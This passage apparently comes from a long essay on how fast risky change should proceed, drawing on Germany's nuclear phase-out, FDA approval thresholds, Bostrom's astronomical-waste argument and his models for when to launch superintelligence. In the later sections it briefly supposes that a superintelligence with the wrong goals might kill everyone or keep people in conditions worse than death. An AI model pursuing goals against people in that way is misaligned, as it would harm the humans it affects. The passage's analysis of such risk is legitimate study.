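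Other estimates vary widely. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attribute 5,800 deaths to the policy as a whole. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000. The hardest thing to know is what Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. It raised its renewable energy targets after deciding to close them, and if it would otherwise have built less wind and solar power, the closures did less harm than a simple comparison suggests. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by removing 30 terawatt-hours of renewable power from the scenario in which the reactors stayed open. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear output after accounting for the faster growth of renewables.

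Germany's mistake was closing its power plants in the wrong order, more than closing them too fast. The government wanted to end both nuclear power and coal, and it started with nuclear, which killed fewer people. Closing the same number of plants in the opposite order would have saved lives.

### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

In 2015, when estimates like these were available for Germany and other countries, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests this is partly because people can see and remember a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Air pollution causes more heart attacks and strokes, but a doctor can't tell which ones cleaner air would have prevented.

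Drug regulators' mistakes can damage their careers, and the harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can find and name the victims. When it holds back a good one, according to FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious. Rewards also favour caution. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the US market, but an official who approved a heart drug eight months early would be unlikely to receive similar recognition.

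This is a good argument, but people often oversimplify it. Some victims of bad products are just as hard to identify. Thalidomide's victims were easy to identify because the drug caused an injury that doctors almost never saw otherwise. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, and no one could say for certain which of its users would have had one anyway. Researchers needed large trials to show that those victims existed. But the victims did have a company to sue, and Merck eventually paid $4.85 billion to settle their claims.

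Some victims of delay are easy to see, too. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they were dying and which drugs they were waiting for. The FDA sped up its procedures over the next few years. The victims who remain invisible are mostly people who would have needed a drug that no company developed because the trials would have cost too much, so they had no drug to demand.

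The people whom caution saves are invisible too. Thousands of Americans now in their sixties have normal limbs because of Kelsey, and none of them knows it. So the hidden victims of delay don't by themselves show that regulators are too slow. Finding that out requires measuring the harm from delay and from haste on the same scale.

### How many bad drugs should a regulator let through?

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did this for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. A regulator can make two mistakes, approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. By convention, trials are designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The same limit applies whether the drug is for a deadly cancer or a mild complaint, and Montazerhodjat and Lo note that medicine took it from quality control in manufacturing.

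They assumed that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two were equally likely before the trial. They used data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm of side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. The harm of rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease it would have treated, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer scores low because most men who have it live with it for years.

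Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, of which 50 work, in trials with 1,027 patients on the drug and 1,027 on a placebo. Under the 2.5% rule, about 40 of the good drugs and about one of the useless ones pass. If the regulator relaxes the rule until a useless drug has a 28% chance of passing, 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones pass. The 9 extra good drugs are worth 9 × 0.71 = 6.4 per patient, and the harm from the 13 extra useless ones is 13 × 0.07 = 0.9, so the looser rule is clearly better. For prostate cancer, the 9 extra good drugs would be worth only 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the stricter rule is better.

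The best rule follows from a short formula. Statisticians reduce a trial to a single score, which averages 0 for a useless drug and some higher number *d* for one that works. More patients make *d* larger. If *R* is the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one, the regulator should approve any drug that scores above

*d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*.

When the two mistakes are equally bad, *R* is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the pass mark lies halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, *R* is about 10 and *d* is 2.83, so the pass mark is about 0.6, far below the conventional 1.96. For prostate cancer, *R* is about 0.7, and with a larger trial *d* is 4.34, so the pass mark rises to 2.25.

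The same calculation also determines the size of the trial, because a larger trial is more accurate but takes longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that the delay from each additional 1,000 patients per group does 4% as much harm as rejecting a good drug altogether. For a deadly disease, a smaller and less certain trial is worth accepting because it finishes sooner.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Pass mark | Chance that a useless drug passes |
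|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 0.59 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 0.97 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 1.64 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 1.85 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 2.25 | 1.2% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. So the usual rule is too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for the mildest.

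The direction of this result is much more certain than the exact numbers. If the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, Montazerhodjat and Lo's figure rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. At 30%, which may be more realistic for such a difficult disease, the same formulas give about 11%.

A bigger problem is that the model counts the full severity of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if every good drug were a cure. Most new drugs for pancreatic cancer have added weeks or months of life. If a drug removes only a tenth of the burden, *R* falls to about 1 and the acceptable rate to about 3.5%, close to the rule the FDA already uses. The case for approving many more drugs is therefore much weaker for the modest improvements that make up most of medicine than it is for cures.

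The model also takes the supply of drugs as given, although a looser rule would attract worse ones. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) considers the company's incentives and puts the cost of a late-stage trial at $200 million. A company that cares only about average profit will test a drug it knows to be useless if approval would earn it enough. That amount is more than $8 billion if the drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, but only about $700 million if the chance is 27.9%, and many drugs earn that much. The paper suggests looser rules for less lucrative drugs, since few companies would be tempted to test useless ones.

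In practice the FDA has moved only part of the way. It has several programmes for serious diseases that shorten reviews or accept early signs of benefit, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention in them of a different statistical threshold. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on trials that formally use earlier evidence. The commentary *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some disappointment that the first approach in the guidance still adjusts the design to meet a fixed rate of false approvals.

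The lesson for gradualism is that no single pace is right for everything. Gradualists who would make a cure for pancreatic cancer wait as long as a cure for baldness, and enthusiasts for speed who want every product out as soon as possible, even treatments for conditions people can live with, are both making the FDA's mistake on a larger scale. The pace should depend on how bad the present situation is, how much the change would improve it, and how much harm it could do if it goes wrong.

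### How far these cases carry over

Even if caution about drugs and reactors has often done more harm than it prevented, the same may not be true of caution about deeper change, because all these cases involve single products whose worst effects had limits. Thalidomide was a catastrophe for the families it reached, but new cases stopped within a year or so of its withdrawal. The polio programme recovered from the Cutter batches in weeks. In the formula, the harm of a wrong approval is 0.07 per patient and falls only on people who take the drug. If the harm could fall on everyone, or last for good, *R* could drop far below 1 even for a deadly disease, and the formula would then justify more caution than any regulator now shows.

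The formula also requires a measurement of the harm. Researchers could quantify side effects because millions of people had already had them and everyone agrees that a heart attack is bad. No such record exists for a change such as the end of ageing. Blackford's argument about radical enhancement suggests that people might not agree, even afterwards, on which of its effects were harms.

Comparison would also be harder with a change that reaches the whole world at once, because no country could wait and watch what happens to the others. Every estimate in these cases depends on a comparison with those who went without the change, such as patients on a placebo, British drug companies, or an imagined Germany with its reactors still running. Kelsey became suspicious of thalidomide partly because of a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who were already taking it.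 America was able to wait safely partly because other countries hadn't waited.

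## How much of the universe is lost by waiting, and does the loss argue for haste?

Drug lag and coal smoke harm people who are alive or soon will be. The loss of cosmic resources matters mainly on the impersonal view, but those resources could support a vast number of good lives. Bostrom estimated that number in *Astronomical Waste* and concluded that it is a reason to put safety first, even though it seems to settle the argument in favour of speed.

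### Counting the lives

Bostrom begins with the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). An advanced civilisation might build a planet-sized computer to run on the energy of each star. One published estimate is that such a machine could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a person's surroundings would add little to this. If a computer that does what a brain does would also have a mind, the number of minds that the supercluster could support at once is

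10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds.

If a life lasts about a century, each century in which starlight goes unused means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century contains about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10²⁹. For comparison, about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

Many people doubt that a computer could have experiences, so Bostrom also calculates the loss for biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, a little more than the Earth's population today, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Dividing again by the number of seconds in a century gives a loss of over 10¹³ lives per second, which is still at least a hundred times the number of people who have lived so far.

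These figures depend on three moral assumptions. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom thinks is safe to assume of a civilisation capable of settling a supercluster. Value must also add up, so that a happy life counts for no less because many other happy people exist. And a good life must count the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom's argument also applies for someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, provided that some significant part of what is good adds up in this way.

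Bostrom's figure for lives lost per second also depends on a less obvious assumption, that a century without people around the stars is lost for good, like a night's income from an empty hotel room. If a civilisation could store matter and energy and use them whenever it liked, it would lose only what burned up or drifted out of reach while it waited. MacAskill draws this distinction between a flow of value and a fixed stock of resources in a comment on the philosopher Toby Ord's work. MacAskill thinks that moving from one to the other would change the analysis considerably, as it certainly would for Bostrom's numbers.

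### How fast the universe slips away

Waiting puts some resources permanently out of reach because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Even light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses "affectable universe" for the region that anything leaving now could still reach. This region is a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Ord measures distance on a grid that stretches with space, so the galaxies stay in place on the grid while the sphere shrinks. Less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach.

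The radius of the sphere shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportion of the volume lost is three times the proportion of the radius lost:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 part in 5.5 billion a year.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. He calculates that the sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because of the uncertainty, so about three become unreachable each year.

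Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but it is a tiny share of the galaxies within reach. A civilisation that waited a million years before setting out would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached. Waiting 100 million years would lose about 2%, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. The last galaxies outside our own small cluster, the Local Group, will pass out of reach in about 150 billion years.

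These proportions hardly depend on how fast the ships are. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at light speed, but it would lose about the same fraction of that matter with each year of delay.

### What a percentage point of risk is worth

Suppose civilisation has a chance *p* of surviving to spread into space, and that doing so without delay would have value *V*. The expected value is *p* × *V*. If value is proportional to resources, waiting *T* years reduces *V* by the fraction *T* ÷ 5.5 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if it raises *p* by a larger fraction than that. The size of *V*, whether 10³⁸ lives or 10⁴⁶, makes no difference because it multiplies both the gain and the loss.

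For example, suppose people could set out now with a 90% chance of survival, or wait a thousand years and have a 90.1% chance. Waiting would add a thousandth of *V* through the better odds and remove less than a five-millionth of it through the lost galaxies, so the gain would be about 6,000 times the loss.

When survival is already likely, the longest delay that is worth accepting for one percentage point less risk is

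0.01 × 5.5 billion = 55 million years.

Bostrom gives a lower figure, over 10 million years. He bases it on the lifespan of galaxies, which he describes only as billions of years, and 1% of one billion years is 10 million. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on Bostrom's idea cites a third approach, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that the universe has lasted for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if its resources were decaying much faster than one part in 10 billion a year. At that rate, a percentage point is worth 100 million years of delay. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, since the delays anyone can cause or prevent last for years or decades.

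Losing three galaxies is still a large loss. On Bostrom's assumptions, bringing the settlement of space forward by a year and changing nothing else would be an extraordinary achievement. But anything powerful enough to hurry a whole civilisation will also affect its chances of survival, and a change in those chances of more than one part in five billion would matter more than the year gained. No one can measure changes in risk that small, so the loss of receding galaxies should almost never determine how fast to go. Ord (2020) writes in *The precipice* that it doesn't justify "a grand strategy of haste".

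Gains other than safety could also justify waiting. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what people went on to do in each galaxy by one part in five billion. The necessary increase in ship speed is even smaller, one part in 16.5 billion, because the reachable volume depends on the cube of speed.

Speeding up progress also has a limited benefit, however long the future is. Imagine a civilisation that lasts a thousand years, with its first year worth 1 unit and its last worth 10. If it skips ahead by a year but still ends on the same date, it loses a year worth 1 and gets an additional year worth about 10, for a net gain of about 9. A civilisation that lasted a million years would gain the same amount, whereas preventing its extinction at the start would save a thousand times as much as for the shorter-lived one. This is why Ord writes, in his summary of *Shaping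 humanity's longterm trajectory*, that it is hard for advancing progress to compete with reducing existential risk.

Faster progress can even turn out to be a loss. If a civilisation eventually destroys itself with a technology that it now invents a year sooner, its end also comes a year sooner, and it has only skipped a year. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the case for speed depends crucially on whether faster progress also brings the end forward, and that we know very little about this.

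Bostrom concludes that the first four priorities of a standard utilitarian should all be to reduce existential risk. He makes an exception for the person-affecting view, on which speed matters much more.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of colonizing space late, but many people now use it for the cost of never doing so, which is billions of times larger than the cost of a year's delay. In 2012, for example, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote of the astronomical waste that would follow if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and others have since called extinction itself an astronomical waste. The encyclopedia entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning. The confusion does some harm, because a reader who knows only the title of Bostrom's paper could easily cite it in favour of haste.

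### Changing the assumptions

The exchange rate of 55 million years depends on assumptions about physics, aliens, ethics and future risk. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Most of the figures are rough calculations, explained below.

| Change in assumption | Value lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Which case becomes weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
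| No change | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 55 million years | |
| Starlight is the only usable energy | 1 part in 2.6 billion | 26 million years | Safety, slightly |
| Expanding rivals | 1 part in 200 million to 1.3 billion | 2 to 13 million years | Both, safety slightly more |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | 1 part in 11 billion | 110 million years | Both, speed more |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 1 part in 100 | 1 year | Both, safety more |
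| A 20% risk of extinction every century, for ever | 1 part in 450 | 6 years | Both, safety more |

Bostrom's paper opens with suns heating empty rooms, and that energy is indeed wasted. Suppose, pessimistically, that a civilisation could use only starlight and that every star were like the Sun, with about 5 billion years left. Each year of delay would then waste about one part in 5 billion of the remaining starlight, in addition to the loss from receding galaxies. The total loss would roughly double but still be tiny.

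The true loss is probably smaller. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun and will burn for much longer, some for trillions of years. Ord calculates that ships travelling near the speed of light would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, while stars were still burning and new ones still forming. Stars also turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light. The lost starlight would therefore matter little to a civilisation that learned to exploit black holes.

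There may even be an advantage in using resources late. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so the same fuel can power more computing in a colder universe. In 500 billion years the background radiation of space will be about a trillion times colder than it is now, and in principle a civilisation could then run a trillion times as many computations on the same energy. Other scientists have questioned this strategy, and it may be impossible to build computers that work at such temperatures. If it works, a patient civilisation would collect its resources early and leave most of them unused for a very long time. Minds that run on computers would lose little by waiting, and Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives per century would no longer measure the loss from delay.

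All of this assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no limit to how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and even less reason to hurry. If dark energy grew denser instead, it would eventually tear galaxies and atoms apart. Current measurements can't rule this out, but they are close enough to a constant density that it would be many billions of years away.

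A race with other civilisations looks like a better reason for haste. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the physicist S. Jay Olson models civilisations that appear at random places and spread at a large fraction of the speed of light until they meet. In his default scenario, they travel at half the speed of light and have already filled about 88% of the universe. A civilisation that started today would end up with an average of 0.31 cubic billion-light-years of space, compared with 20,000 for an unobstructed pulse of light. A very early civilisation could expect several hundred times as much space as one that starts now. Olson chose the numbers for convenience and doesn't claim that this scenario is the most likely.

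Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate from evidence how much of the universe other civilisations already hold. If life has to get through several very improbable steps before it produces a civilisation, most civilisations should appear late, on planets around long-lived stars. On most of the assumptions they consider, more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, which would make us surprisingly early. They suggest that we are early because expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe, leaving nowhere for new ones to evolve undisturbed. On their estimates, such civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

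Nobody has seen an expanding civilisation, but this is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because if a civilisation expands at close to the speed of light, the first light from its expansion arrives only shortly before its ships. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, finds that astronomers could see no other civilisations even if they already filled a substantial fraction of the universe. Still, Hanson and colleagues base their estimates on very little evidence, mainly the history of life on one planet, our date in the history of the universe, and a sky that looks empty.

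If they are right, each expanding civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which at today's density would fill a sphere with a radius of roughly 300 million to 2 billion light years. If ours sets out a year late and the rivals on every side travel at nearly the speed of light, its boundary with each of them moves inwards by about half a light year. Our civilisation then loses between one part in 200 million and one part in 1.3 billion of its share, so a percentage point of risk is equivalent to a delay of between 2 and 13 million years. In Olson's default scenario, an advantage of several hundredfold builds up over about 6 billion years, which averages out at a similar rate of one part in a billion per year.

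Waiting would lose us resources faster if a rival civilisation were close. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that the first civilisation to reach a galaxy keeps it, and works out what happens if we see a rival just starting to expand. Suppose it began 3 billion light years away and both sides travel at 90% of the speed of light. By the time we see it start, it has already covered nine-tenths of the distance to us. Olson's formula then leaves us with about 6% of the volume that we could have had alone, mostly in a cone pointing away from the rival. Faster travel would shrink our share further, because the rival would also be faster and would have started earlier. Even then, waiting another million years would lose us only about 0.3% of what remained. For a delay of a few decades to matter, the rival would have to be extremely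 close to us, and the chance that it is there now is minute.

The sums also leave out the moral value of what rivals would do with the galaxies they reach. On the impersonal view, it doesn't matter who lives the good lives. If another civilisation fills a galaxy with happy beings, the galaxy isn't wasted, and we have less reason to race for it. Human extinction would also be a smaller loss to the universe, because others would eventually use most of what we left behind. Rivals whose lives went well would therefore weaken the cosmic case for both speed and safety. Rivals who spread misery, or nothing of value, would restore both, though with a smaller share of the universe at stake.

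Value may grow more slowly than resources, so twice as many galaxies may not be twice as good. For example, a civilisation's value might depend partly on its variety, and the billionth galaxy might add little that is new. If value grows with the square root of resources, losing one part in 5.5 billion of the galaxies each year reduces value by only half that fraction, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 110 million years. In the extreme case, a single galaxy provides everything worth having, so losing the others would not reduce value at all, but extinction would still destroy all of it.

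This objection greatly weakens the case for cosmic haste. It also lowers the total value of the future, so reducing existential risk no longer automatically outweighs every other good cause, though reducing that risk still matters far more than saving galaxies.

How much delay a reduction in risk can justify depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% a year, delaying the whole future by a year loses 1% of its value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to one year. At 0.1% a year, the same reduction justifies up to ten years, and at one part in a million a year, up to 10,000 years.

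Anyone who discounts at 1% a year and would otherwise favour a 20-year pause should therefore require it to reduce existential risk by about 20 percentage points. But discounting at that rate also removes the cosmic stakes from the argument. A benefit 10,000 years from now is worth less than 10⁻⁴³ of the same benefit today, and the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. The remaining reason for haste is the cost of delay in this century and the next few. Bostrom says his conclusion about waste can survive some discounting, but the rate would have to be extremely low. Many philosophers think the date of a benefit shouldn't affect its value at all.

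### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most serious challenge to Bostrom's conclusion in *High risk, low reward*. He grants Bostrom's ethics but questions his picture of the future, pointing out that preventing one catastrophe is worth a great deal only if another doesn't follow soon after.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is worth the same amount *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. A civilisation that gets through the present century can expect a future worth *v* ÷ *r*, counting the century it has just survived. With a risk of 20% this is five centuries' worth. If people now reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, they raise the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The benefit is

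*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the starting level cancels out. Even removing the risk completely is worth only one additional century, which is a lot but not astronomical.

But later centuries could be worth far more than this one, particularly if civilisation is spreading through space. Thorstad tries several rates of growth, of which cubic growth is the most relevant, because a civilisation that expands at a steady speed in all directions fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. With cubic growth, reducing this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 billion times if it is 0.02%. So on these models, people who think the risk is high have less reason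 to believe that reducing it now has astronomical value than people who think it is low.

They can escape this conclusion if the danger is temporary. Thorstad illustrates this with someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend nearly everything on getting through it, but if it lasts a year, the person is almost certain to die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. For humanity, suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

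Bostrom's argument therefore needs a short period of acute risk followed by a very safe one. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how it could grow wise enough to reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds within a few centuries. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a small part of the danger. Ord estimates that natural disasters have a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, compared with one in six for all risks. A colony on Mars might not be safe from an engineered disease or a hostile AI.

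These objections seem fair, but they don't show that the danger will last. The paper also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks, because the question is too large to settle there. Many people who expect the danger to be short would give that reason. It would be odd to be certain that the danger will continue for thousands of years, and even a one in ten chance that it is short and that great safety follows would preserve a tenth of the astronomical value, which is still an astronomical amount.

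Thorstad notes that a constant risk works like a discount rate, which also changes how much is lost by delay. Suppose that a 20% risk per century continues whatever anyone does, and that most of the good things come only after some great advance. Each year of waiting then brings a 0.22% chance that people never get to enjoy them. Raising the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 81% makes the future 1.25% more valuable, which would justify a delay of about six years, compared with 55 million years in the earlier calculation.

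The lost galaxies also count for almost nothing in this calculation, because at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about one in five billion. A confirmed pessimist therefore has a reason to hurry towards benefits that people can enjoy soon, such as cures, but almost none to worry about losing galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe.

### Safety first, at what speed?

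Bostrom's conclusion about safety supports slowing down only if slowing down makes an existential catastrophe less likely, though people often take it as a general argument for delay. Waiting has dangers of its own, and these can be weighed against the lost galaxies in the same way. A century of delay loses about one part in 55 million of the reachable galaxies. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from natural disasters alone over the same period is about 5,500 times larger. If faster progress would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes a century sooner, that protection is a much better reason to hurry than the galaxies lost in that time.

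Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress could be safer. They accept that speeding up may raise the yearly risk in the short run. But if each level of technology has its own yearly risk, a civilisation that moves through the levels faster spends less time exposed to each. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety, so faster growth could bring forward the time when people spend enough to make the risk low.

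Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020. That version treated consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. It also showed what would happen if societies divided their resources in the best possible way, but real governments have good reason to leave the expense of global safety to each other. Some safety technologies are also dangerous themselves, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

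The argument about time spent at each level is harder to dismiss, but it covers only state risk, which builds up as long as people remain in a dangerous condition. Transition risk comes from making the change, and rushing may well increase it. Suppose that waiting fifty years would reduce the chance of a fatal mistake with a new technology from 5% to 3%, but add half a percentage point of risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases. On the impersonal view, people should wait. If the added risk were three percentage points, they should go ahead. In both cases, waiting fifty years would lose about one part in 110 million of the galaxies, far too little to change the answer.

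## How long should we wait if only people alive today count?

In 2003, Bostrom argued for putting safety before speed, but he made an exception for anyone who holds the person-affecting view. They have to weigh safety against speed, because people now alive can enjoy an advanced civilisation only if it arrives before they die. He made the same argument for speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*.

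Bostrom did not try to work out how fast to go until 2026, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He sets the impersonal view aside and asks which launch date would be best for people who already exist. He also ignores what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful launch would end ageing and give everyone about 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy as long as

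(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, the average is still 140 years, although nine times out of ten everybody dies at once.

The limit depends on the size of the gain. Suppose superintelligence cured some diseases but did nothing about ageing, and people had 60 years left instead of 40. Then launching raises life expectancy only if (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so the risk *x* must be below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, each year would count double and the limit would rise to 67%.

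These calculations assign a failed launch a value of zero. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, which could make an even higher chance of building one tolerable. Several readers said it might instead keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which would lower the tolerable chance, and nobody knows which correction is larger.

### The best date

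Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Before the launch, everyone has a constant yearly chance of dying of *m*₀ = 1/40. After a successful launch it falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and declines over time, so that after *t* years it is

*p*₀ × *e*^(−*rt*).

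Here *r* measures the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The launch date that gives people the most years of life on average is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

With the risk falling by 10% a year, (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) is about 5.37. At a starting risk of 5%, the bracket is 0.27, so people should launch now. At 20%, it is 1.07 and the wait is about eight months. At 50%, it is 2.68 and the wait is a little over nine years.

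The formula compares the safety gained by waiting with the loss from deaths during the wait. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a successful launch. During that year 2.5% of people die who would have had an even chance of surviving a launch today, which subtracts 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 5%, a year adds only half a point, and deaths subtract about 2.4. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of about 19%, so people should launch when the risk falls to that level, whether it started at 20% or at 50%.

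If the risk really is falling, the launch date this model gives gets a year closer every year, because the formula is in effect a rule about the level of risk. One reader had worried that a society using the model would never launch, because each year it would recalculate the date and find it as far off as before.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
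|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14 years where this one has 31. A reader who reran the model found the slip.)

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so waiting longer gains little. When it is slow, people die during the wait while safety hardly improves. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait that any rate of progress can justify is just under ten years, and if the risk falls by less than 2.3% a year, it is best to launch today. Fast progress lets people launch at a risk of a few percent, but with slow progress they may give up on reducing the risk and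 launch when it is still above 50%.

In the model, the exact launch date also seems to matter less than the speed of safety research. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting the ideal eight months instead of launching today adds about ten months to the average life. Making the risk fall by 50% a year and launching at the best time adds about 150 years.

All these dates depend heavily on the assumption that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, 2.5% of people would die each year, or about 205 million of the 8.2 billion now alive. The real number is about 63 million, or 0.8%, because most people are young or middle-aged and their highest risks are decades away. With the real death rate, rising as today's population ages, the risk at which people should launch falls from 19% to somewhere between 6% and 9%. The best wait becomes roughly ten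 years instead of eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and about seventeen years instead of nine from 50%. At 5%, launching today is still best. Nuclear war and other dangers could justify the higher death rate, but only if they added about 1.7 percentage points to everyone's annual chance of dying. Bostrom's later models start from the same 1-in-40 hazard, so their results also lean towards early launch.

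### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three things missing from the first models. The table shows how each changes the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
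| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The discount rate here reflects only impatience, and it lowers the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a rate many governments would consider ordinary, 1,400 years of life are worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the tolerable risk therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

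If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because a better future also gives them more reason to make sure they reach it. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who discount the future at 3% shouldn't launch immediately when the risk is above 34% and falling by 10% a year.

The quality of life afterwards can also reverse the effect of impatience. With a 50% starting risk and life equally good before and after, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. When life afterwards is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

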